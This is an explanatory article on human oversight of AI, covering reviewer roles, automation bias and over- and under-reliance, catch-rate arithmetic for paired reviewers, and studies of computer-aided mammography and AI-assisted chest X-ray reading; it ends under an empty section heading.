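# Human oversight of AI when reviewers differ in how they rely on it

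## What a human reviewer of AI is meant to do, and how reviewers differ

In human oversight of AI, a reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's output or actions and can correct, reject or stop them. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already scored, a loan officer may grant a loan that the system recommended refusing, and a programmer approves the commands that a coding assistant is about to run. The EU AI Act legally requires oversight for high-risk systems. Much of the case for using imperfect AI also depends on oversight, because occasional errors seem tolerable if somebody catches them.

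Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They consider it effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A hospital that gives a reviewer the authority to overrule the software therefore still lacks effective oversight if she lets the errors through. Whether she does depends on both the reviewer herself and how the hospital has set up her job.

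### Approving, intervening and reviewing afterwards

Human reviewers are commonly described as "in", "on" or "over" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead distinguish reviewers' roles causally, by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If no decision can take effect without her, she works as a gate and is in the loop. If the decision takes effect by default but she can block or change it, she works as a switch and is on the loop. The two can look very similar on screen. Software that acts only once a person clicks "approve" has a gate, while software that announces its action and allows a short time for a veto has a switch. If the reviewer dozes off, the gated system stops, but the system with the veto window carries on.

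A gate does not prove that the reviewer exercises judgement, though, because Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine. They hold that oversight in the legal sense requires a person who is not only in the right position but also prepared and able to intervene.

A reviewer who approves each output has to judge every item afresh, however many came before it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, have to assess each step as an expert would, remember the plan and foresee side effects while requests for permission keep arriving. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve, a habit called approval fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible by construction for agents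 on long tasks.

A reviewer who monitors an AI must watch for long stretches and then act quickly and competently. According to Gaube and colleagues, the sign of trouble must be available to the reviewer, and she must notice it and read it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is still feasible in the time left. A failure at any of these points looks the same from outside, because the error goes through. People are also poorly suited to prolonged passive watching. Mitchell and colleagues connect the problem with an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice the operator gets, and the less ready she is when she has to step in.

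Reviewing afterwards removes much of the time pressure. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read logs of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers after the students have received them. Baum and Laux treat such review as a way to change the system's future behaviour, since the decision has already taken effect. A reviewer who looks only at aggregate figures ("over the loop") can cover far more cases but notices harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends combining these forms of oversight according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval reserved for high-value cases and vulnerable people.

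The aims of oversight also vary. The first aim Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the AI appears to be working normally. The hardest aim is complementarity, which they call synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The natural measure of error detection is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects and corrects.

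### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is how far a reviewer's final decision follows the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a reviewer with thirty seconds left to decide may well follow advice she does not trust.

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies these terms to checking a piece of writing, where overreliance means failing to detect the errors in a faulty output and underreliance means needlessly correcting or doubting a sound one.

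Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, traces two types of error to it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts wrongly by following the aid's output.

Spell-checkers can cause errors of both omission and commission. A writer makes an error of omission when she leaves "form" where she meant "from" because no red line appeared, and one of commission when she rewrites a correct sentence because a green line did. CBS News reported on an older University of Pittsburgh study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's underlining and half without. According to Government Technology, students with high scores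 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, made five errors on average without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Some of these were errors of commission. According to WORLD's *Bouncing spell check*, the software also flagged correct phrases, and students added mistakes in response. Each average is based on only roughly eight students, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But the gap between stronger and weaker students shrank from about seven errors to one, apparently because the stronger students did more checking of their own without the software and so had more to lose by relying on it.

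A NASA study, *Automation*, tested whether such results come from carelessness that would exist even without the software. It compared performance on the same events in the same tasks, with and without an automated aid, and found that having the aid caused the omission errors. On events where the aid did not err, people who had it did modestly better than those who did not. An aid can therefore improve the overall score while making people perform worse when it errs, which is when a reviewer is needed.

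Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that the term "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of these failures. An operator who does not react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm may have been lazy, or she may have sensibly inferred that there was no danger because the alarm is nearly always right. It seems safest to use "over-reliance" only for the observable acceptance of wrong advice, and to leave the cause open.

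Experience can reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among highly experienced ones. The less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, accepting risk categories that were too high. Omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience.

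### Why following the AI more is not the same as deciding better

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. A reviewer who follows all ten makes seven correct decisions, while one who overrides all ten makes three. The second reviewer catches every wrong recommendation, a catch rate of 100%, so catch rate alone is not enough to judge how good a reviewer is.

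If the reviewer follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If she instead overrides three right ones, she follows four right and three wrong recommendations, and only four decisions are correct. Reliance is 70% in both cases, but final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" mainly for totals, comparing the share of advice a person follows with the share that is right. By that measure, the reviewer with four correct decisions neither over-relies nor under-relies, although she accepted three wrong recommendations and rejected three right ones. Counting decision by decision avoids this problem because it includes both kinds of error.

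What about a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad at all? Write *p* for the AI's accuracy and *a* for the share of advice she follows. Her expected accuracy is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

With both at 70%, this gives 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, the figure rises steadily with *a*, so following the AI more helps her. But at best, by following everything, she only matches the AI's accuracy, *p*. A reviewer can improve on the AI only by overriding wrong advice more readily than right advice. The room for improvement also shrinks as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who follows less than 80% of its advice is certain to be less accurate than the AI.

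Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to an AI that is right 70% of the time, each of which raises final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is right. With the second, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy. Reporting the catch rate as well would show that people catch all of the AI's errors with the first explanation and none with the second.

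### Traits, slow changes and passing states

Some differences between reviewers are fairly stable, such as skill at the task and need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Age and experience change over years, while fatigue and time pressure can change within an hour. An employer can measure a stable trait once and assign work by it for a long time, but a fatigue test in the morning is a poor guide to how tired the same reviewer will be that afternoon.

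Personal traits don't consistently predict how people rely on AI. *Students’ Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people with a high need for cognition overrelied less. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that need for cognition did not predict how often people turned to AI for a task, while a favourable attitude toward AI did. These findings are compatible, since choosing to use an AI is different from accepting its wrong answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports a result that is harder to explain, in which people who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were less accurate at judging AI output.

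Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) cite research in which the effect of an alerting tool varied with both the user's ability and the difficulty of the task. They question the common assumption that each tool has one ideal sensitivity for all users.

In an event-planning task, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a correlation of zero between age and reliance on the advice, and no relation with gender or education. People who used generative AI more often relied on the advice slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). The paper suggests that reliance may depend on how the advice strikes a person at that moment. Job experience is a better predictor. Romeo and Conti find broad agreement across the studies they review that it is the most important protection against automation bias, though experts still fall for wrong advice. Knowledge of AI has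 a less consistent effect. In one study they cover, people with slightly more than minimal knowledge overrelied most, and people with extensive knowledge had the best balance.

Trust belongs in all three groups. Romeo and Conti distinguish a general propensity to trust, which is a trait, from trust that builds up through use and trust in the particular situation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which the general propensity failed to predict reliance. It proposes that trust at the moment of decision does predict it, with reviewers accepting more wrong advice when their trust is high and rejecting more right advice when it is low. A dermatology study in Romeo and Conti's review may connect the two kinds of trust, because it found that the general propensity affected overreliance only indirectly, through trust in the situation. If that holds more widely, a personality questionnaire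 will only weakly predict what a reviewer does at a given time. Time pressure also acts in the short term, and Romeo and Conti report that people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion.

### Why an average catch rate is not a guarantee

Suppose half the reviewers in an organisation catch 95% of the AI's errors and the other half catch 55%. The mean catch rate is 75%, which is also the correct probability of catching a single error assigned to a reviewer at random.

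When the same reviewer sees several errors, the chance of missing them all depends on how much reviewers differ as well as on their average catch rate. If missing one error does not change a reviewer's chance of missing the next, a strong reviewer misses three in a row with probability 0.05³, about 0.01%, and a weak reviewer with probability 0.45³, about 9.1%. For a reviewer picked at random, the chance is the average of the two, about 4.6%. If every reviewer caught 75% of errors, it would be 0.25³, about 1.6%. The difference between reviewers therefore nearly triples the risk at the same average catch rate, and almost all of that risk comes from the weak half.

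The arithmetic also applies to one reviewer whose accuracy varies. If she catches 95% of errors when fresh and 55% when tired, and is tired half the time, three errors on three unrelated days will all get past her 1.6% of the time. That rises to 4.6% if the errors come in a single work session, because she is either fresh for all of them or tired for all of them.

A common remedy is to have a second reviewer check each item. The chance that both miss an error depends on how they are paired. If a strong reviewer, who misses 5% of errors, always works with a weak one, who misses 45%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25%. With random pairs from a large pool, it is 0.25², or 6.25%. If strong reviewers work together and weak reviewers work together, the strong pairs miss 0.25% and the weak pairs 20.25%, an average of 10.25%. The staff, their cost and their mean catch rate are the same in each case,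 but the share of errors missed differs by a factor of more than four. Two colleagues at the end of the same night shift are in effect a weak pair, even if both review well in the morning.

### When reviewers find the same errors hard

So far, every error has been equally hard for a given reviewer to catch. Now half the AI's errors are easy to catch and half are hard. Strong reviewers miss none of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, while weak reviewers miss 20% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones. Overall, strong reviewers still catch 95% of errors and weak reviewers still catch 55%.

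| Pairing | Both miss, all errors equally hard | Both miss, same errors hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong with weak | 2.25% | 3.5% |
| Random | 6.25% | 8.5% |
| Like with like | 10.25% | 13.5% |

Pairing strong reviewers with weak ones is still the best arrangement, but every arrangement performs worse. Runs of misses also become more common if the errors come in batches of one kind, for example because the AI repeats a mistake. When three errors are either all easy or all hard, a random reviewer misses all three 8.8% of the time, up from 4.6%.

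The general rule comes from software engineering, where two independently written programs can be used to guard against each other's faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input has a difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independent programs both fail on an input of difficulty θ with probability θ². The average of θ² over all inputs equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. If reviewers replace programs and AI errors replace inputs, the rule gives the 8.5% in the table, which is 6.25% plus a variance of 2.25%.

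The extra term can be much larger than the rest. In a toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, over a hundred times higher. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Even so, systems that took the majority output of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

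Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model to such readings and simulated different pairings, counting a cancer as caught if either reader flagged it. With the English data, single readers missed about 21% of cancers. Random pairs missed about 15%, compared with the roughly 4.5% expected if misses were independent. The data include cancers that doctors diagnosed only between screening rounds, and some of those may have been invisible to any reader, which is the extreme case of a hard item. Pairing readers with similar catch rates raised the misses to about 19%, in line with the arithmetic above. Pairing readers with dissimilar catch rates brought no significant gain over random pairs in England, Sweden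 or Norway. The benefit of strong-with-weak pairing in the table therefore seems to be an upper estimate that applies to a workforce with a very wide spread of skill.

Two reviewers catch more errors together when they find different errors hard. Suppose one misses 5% of numerical errors and 45% of errors in wording, and a colleague has the reverse pattern. If the two kinds are equally common, each reviewer catches 75% of errors. Together they miss only 2.25%, provided their misses are independent within each kind, which is as few as a pair in which one reviewer misses 5% of all errors and the other misses 45%. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) restates the corresponding result for software, that teams that deliberately work in different ways can produce programs that fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.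 A second reviewer with the same training, the same hours and the same AI suggestion on the screen adds much less, as does a machine that misses the same cases as its human partner.

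## Breast screening: a computer aid that helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast screening came on the market in 1998. The software analyses a digitised mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on areas that might show cancer. A specialist, called a reader, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The makers intended prompts only to stop readers from overlooking suspicious areas. Readers still had to judge whether an area looked like cancer.

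Taylor, Champness and colleagues tested one such product, the R2 ImageChecker, for the British National Health Service (*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, 2005). Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each judged 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with prompts and once without, in random order. Prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recalled, or to specificity, the share of healthy women they did not recall. Radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly either. In a second experiment, with cases chosen to favour the software, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with prompts, just short of statistical significance.

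The first experiment found no average effect, but many individual decisions had changed. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed the data. In 2,994 decisions about cancers, readers missed 741 without prompts and 724 with them. But 220 decisions went from wrong to right when prompts were present, and 202 went from right to wrong. Experts often contradict themselves when they read the same image twice, so much of this could be noise. Still, the changes tended to follow the software's output. Where it had marked the cancer, 147 decisions improved and 113 got worse. Where it had missed the cancer, 73 improved and 89 got worse.

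### Difficulty, ability and impact

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, asked whether the gains and losses fell on different readers. They gave each cancer a difficulty, *d*, which is the share of readers who missed it without prompts. The average was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader recalled them. They also gave each reader an ability score, *s*, based on her readings without prompts:

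*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 25% of the healthy women has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75, so she scores 0.55. A reader who recalls women at random scores about 0 however many she recalls, because she loses as much specificity as she gains in sensitivity. A perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

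Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two logistic regression models, one to the readings without prompts and one to the readings with them. Each model predicts the probability *p* that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*. Logistic regression works with the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. If *D* and *S* are difficulty and ability converted to a log-odds scale, the models are:

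without prompts: log-odds of recall = a₀ + a₁*D* + a₂*D*³ + a₃*S*² + a₄*DS*

with prompts: log-odds of recall = b₀ + b₁*D* + b₂*DS* + b₃*DS*²

A stepwise procedure chose these terms from a longer list, adding a term only when it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The products of *D* and *S* let the effect of ability depend on how hard the cancer is. The impact of the software is the difference between the two predictions:

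impact(*d*, *s*) = *p* with prompts − *p* without prompts.

For a reader of ability 0.51 and a cancer of difficulty 0.28, the models predict that prompts raise the probability of recall from 66.3% to 75.0%, an increase of 8.7 percentage points. For a reader of ability 0.76 and a cancer of difficulty 0.50, they predict that prompts lower it from 73.5% to 51.0%, a decrease of 22.5 points. Only one of the 50 readers had an ability that high, so the second prediction is weak evidence about strong readers in general.

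### Cancers gained and lost

To check the models against the raw data, Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the computer aid's estimated impact and looked for natural dividing lines. An ability of 0.65 separated the 6 most discriminating readers from the other 44, and a difficulty of 0.5 separated the 15 harder cancers from the 45 easier ones. Two of the four combinations of reader group and cancer group stood out.

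| Readers and cancers | Sensitivity without prompts | Change with prompts (95% interval) | Cancers per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 0.898 | +0.016 (0.003 to 0.028) | 0.7 gained |
| 6 most discriminating readers, 15 harder cancers | 0.404 | −0.145 (−0.257 to −0.034) | 2.2 lost |

The last column multiplies each change by the number of cancers, so 0.016 × 45 gives 0.72 and 0.145 × 15 gives 2.2. Each strong reader therefore lost about three times as many cancers as each weaker reader gained. The group still had a small net gain, with about 32 extra recalls against 13 lost ones, because there were so many more weaker readers. That net gain of 19 is close to the 17 in the full data, so the other two combinations together added almost no net change. If the estimates are right, software that helps a screening centre with weaker readers could cause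 a centre staffed by readers like the top six to miss more cancers.

### How well the finding holds up

The dividing lines were found by searching the same data they were used to summarise. The confidence intervals do not account for this search, so they are too narrow. The evidence of harm to strong readers also rests on very few decisions. Six readers and 15 cancers give 90 decisions, one of which is missing, and a fall of 0.145 amounts to about 13 of them.

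Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. Each reader's ability score and baseline sensitivity come from the same session without prompts. A reader who was lucky in that session would score high on both, and would tend to do worse in the other session even if the software had no effect. Two lucky recalls among the 60 cancers would lift a score from 0.62 to above 0.65.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the top six readers' drop could be due to luck. Without prompts, they recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers, compared with 30.6% for all 50 readers together. If their whole lead were luck, we would expect a drop of 9.8 points, about two-thirds of the observed 14.5. That would leave roughly four decisions attributable to the software. Some of their lead was presumably real, so luck probably explains less of the drop than this.

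Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean mattered much, because readers' ability did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity in the session without prompts (*p* = 0.08). This is weak evidence, since fifty readers are too few for a *p*-value of 0.08 to rule out a correlation. The top six also recalled more of the cancers in that session than the other readers did (79% against 75%).

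This objection applies much less to the gain for weaker readers. These 44 readers make up most of the sample, so their baseline on the easier cancers was only 0.003 below the overall average, and regression to the mean would raise it very little. Regression to the mean should also make the cancers that look hardest in one session look slightly easier in the next, but the strong readers found them harder.

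In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues later used 5,839 written reports from the experiment to see which areas of each image the readers had considered suspicious. Prompts again helped less able readers with moderately difficult features, while the top 10–20% of readers did worse on some of these features. But the reports come from the same sessions, so any chance effects in them would also affect this analysis.

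The test differed from ordinary screening, which limits how far the result applies. A third of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in practice, and readers worked alone, without the earlier images they would normally consult. Cancers that are hard to detect may also be more or less common elsewhere, which would change the balance of gains and losses. The small gain for weaker readers seems fairly credible. Some harm to stronger readers is plausible, but the estimate of 2.2 cancers per reader is probably too high.

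### When the reader and the software miss the same cancers

The reanalysis grew out of the research on software diversity by Littlewood and colleagues. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to a reader and a detection tool. Suppose that a suspicious area gets proper attention whenever either of them notices it. Detection then fails only when both miss it, and the probability of that is

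P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The two probabilities on the right are averages over all cancers. The covariance measures how much the software's and the reader's chances of missing a cancer rise and fall together from one cancer to the next. It is positive if the same cancers are hard for both. The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that for any particular cancer, a miss by the software does not change the reader's chance of missing it.

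For example, suppose three-quarters of cancers are easy to detect and one quarter are hard, and the reader and the software each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Both then miss 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.7², or 13%, of cancers instead of the 6.25% that multiplying the averages gives, so the covariance is 6.75 percentage points. A second program that misses 30% of the easy cancers but only 10% of the hard ones also misses 25% overall. It complements this reader far better, because the reader and the program both miss only 4% of cancers, and the covariance is −2.25 points.

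The R2 ImageChecker resembled the first program. In the data that Alberdi and colleagues analysed, readers without prompts missed 24.7% of cancers and the software missed 25%. If these misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 6.2% of cancers, but the actual overlap was 14.3%. Readers who acted on every correct prompt, and still found every cancer they would have found without prompts, would therefore have missed 14.3% of cancers. The real readers missed 24.2% with prompts.

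So readers failed to use most of the help that was available, and some of their decisions got worse. Conditional independence cannot account for the second of these, because it treats the reader's own detection as unaffected by the software. Strigini and colleagues doubted the assumption from the start and proposed a second model without it. For each class of cancers,

P(reader fails) = P(fails | software right) × P(software right) + P(fails | software wrong) × P(software wrong).

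The two conditional probabilities can take any values, so the model allows for a reader who is misled by wrong output. It also shows where better software would help. In an invented example where 10% of cancers are difficult, the reader fails on 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader's success on easy cancers hardly depends on the prompts. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are much rarer. These predictions hold only if readers do not change their behaviour as the software improves.

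### Experiments with wrong prompts

If missing prompts mislead readers, the harm to the top six should show up mainly on cancers that the software missed. The 2013 data do not show this clearly. The effect on these readers was not significant for correctly or incorrectly prompted cancers taken separately, and the largest fall in the fitted models was for correctly prompted ones. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested the idea more directly, using 60 cases that included 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9.

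Twenty readers from the original experiment judged these cases with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers for a comparison they had not planned. These readers judged the same cases without the software and recalled 68%. After six experienced readers re-examined the cancers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those, readers recalled 61% of the cancers with the software and 73% without it. The gap was widest for cancers with no prompts at all, where readers recalled 33% with the software and 54% without it.

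The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with the software but only 6 of the 19 without it. The group with the software also did worse on correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%, not a significant difference) and recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That would explain part of the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points.

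Few readers seem to have noticed how poor the software's output was. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, eight thought the cases were no harder than the earlier ones, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

An expert may miss a cancer the software fails to mark because she pays less attention to an image without prompts, or because she notices something ambiguous and takes the lack of a prompt as evidence that it is harmless. The second explanation fits observations that some readers cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Relying on a missing prompt in this way would also be quite reasonable with software that marks most healthy mammograms and usually marks cancers. *Computer Aided Detection* suggests that stronger readers suffer more because weaker ones would have missed the harder cancers anyway. This can only be part of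 the answer, because the 44 weaker readers recalled 29% of those cancers without prompts, so their detection rate could have fallen too. The experiment compared group averages, so it supports the idea that wrong output misleads readers, but not that it misleads strong readers most.

Other studies of CAD disagree about the harm. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, and found that the radiologists were less likely to recall visible cancers that the software had left unmarked. But Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in a British evaluation called *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, concluded that missing prompts did not adversely influence radiologists. They suggest that looking at the mammogram a second time may itself improve performance. The order of work could matter, since a reader who commits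 to a judgement before seeing any prompts has less opportunity to be misled by them.

### Newer AI and differences between readers

Current AI systems for mammography do better on average. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, included 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading, the rates were 5.70 with AI and 5.01 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that cancers appearing between screening rounds were 12% less common in MASAI's AI group, though this difference was not significant. All these figures compare ways of organising screening, so some readers could still do worse with AI even when the average is higher.

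Smaller studies that do separate readers had mixed results. *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization* tested ten radiologists and found that senior ones gained most from AI and junior ones least, perhaps because seniors were better at judging its suggestions. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, by contrast, AI significantly raised the sensitivity of the two trainees, the weakest of its four readers. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 Korean study of five breast specialists and five general radiologists. With AI, sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 88.6% among the specialists and from 52.1% to 79.4% among the general radiologists, narrowing the gap from 22.5 percentage points to 9.2.

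None of these three results shows AI harming the stronger group. But the studies grouped readers by seniority or specialty rather than measured ability, and the groups were tiny. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review covering several kinds of cancer, found signs that less experienced readers benefit more, but many of the studies it reviewed had only one reader at a given level of experience.

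Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from a strong AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from two London centres to simulate replacing the second human reader with AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration.

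The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly recalled. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known cancer location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who checked its mark would have found nothing there. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. Overruling the AI also spared many healthy women a recall, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The final result was about as good as with two human readers (49.2% of all cancers recalled, against 48.0%), but most of the AI's potential for earlier detection was lost.

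In November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial this large could show whether AI hinders the strongest readers, if researchers first measure each reader's ability on a separate set of cases. Otherwise regression to the mean would again make the best readers appear to get worse.

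## Chest X-rays: whether expertise predicts who benefits from AI

If AI helps some radiologists and hinders others, a hospital would want to know who benefits before it introduces the software. Seniority is the obvious predictor to try, because every hospital has it on file. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment large enough to test this. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system, with and without an AI's predictions. For each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. The AI was CheXpert, a research model that estimates the same probabilities from the image alone.

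Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

On the two main findings, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

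Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. Their model uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), in place of probabilities:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. For someone who combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and she adjusts the strength for what she has already seen. The radiologists' *b* was smaller than their *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image.

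For example, suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 50% (even odds) because of a faint shadow that the AI has also detected. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 if she had seen nothing, but by only 1.5 given what she already knows. The correct answer is then 60%, but if she counts the shadow twice, she arrives at 80%. If she also gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 67%. Double counting can make her assessment worse than it was without the AI, while giving the AI too little weight can only waste some of its help.

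### How much the benefit varies

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for differences in how AI affected individual radiologists, given that its average effect was flat. They analysed 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. Their main measure was absolute error, the gap between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average on a scale from 0 to 100. If the experts average 95 and a radiologist gives 80, her error is 15. Her benefit from AI is her error without it minus her error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

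Individual benefits ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 on a 100-point scale. These benefits are larger than they look because errors are small even without AI, when the radiologists' averages ranged from about 6 to 14. Most findings are absent from most X-rays and easy to rule out. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, benefits ranged from −8.914 to 5.563.

Some of any such spread is luck. Most of the radiologists read only 30 cases with AI and 30 without, and a few unusually hard cases in one set can make the AI look helpful or harmful. Yu and colleagues therefore used empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each person's result toward the group average, and pulls harder when the result is less reliable:

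adjusted benefit = *w* × own result + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *V*/(*V* + *S*²).

*S* is the standard error of the radiologist's own result, and *V* is the variance of true benefits across radiologists. *V* can't be observed directly, so the method estimates it by subtracting the variance that sampling error would produce from the observed variance. Suppose the average benefit is 0.1, *V* is 0.25, and one radiologist shows a benefit of 2.1 with a standard error of 1. Then *w* is 0.2 and her adjusted benefit is 0.5. With a standard error of 0.5, *w* would be 0.5 and her adjusted benefit 1.1. If radiologists did not truly differ, the estimate of *V* would be close to zero and every adjusted benefit would be close to the average. The adjusted benefits were not all close to the average, which is the best evidence that the differences are real.

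Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median benefit, as a perfect predictor would. The upper half gained 0.472 points on average and the lower half lost 0.357, a difference of about 0.83. They then tried to reproduce this split using whether each radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology and had used AI tools before. They fitted a model to half the radiologists, used it to predict the benefit of the other half, and then swapped the halves. The group with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.070 points, less than the 0.091 gained by the group with the lower predicted benefit. None of the three characteristics predicted the benefit when used alone either. The uncertainty on both gains is about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still have a modest effect, but nothing close to 0.83.

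### Why skill seems to predict benefit when it may not

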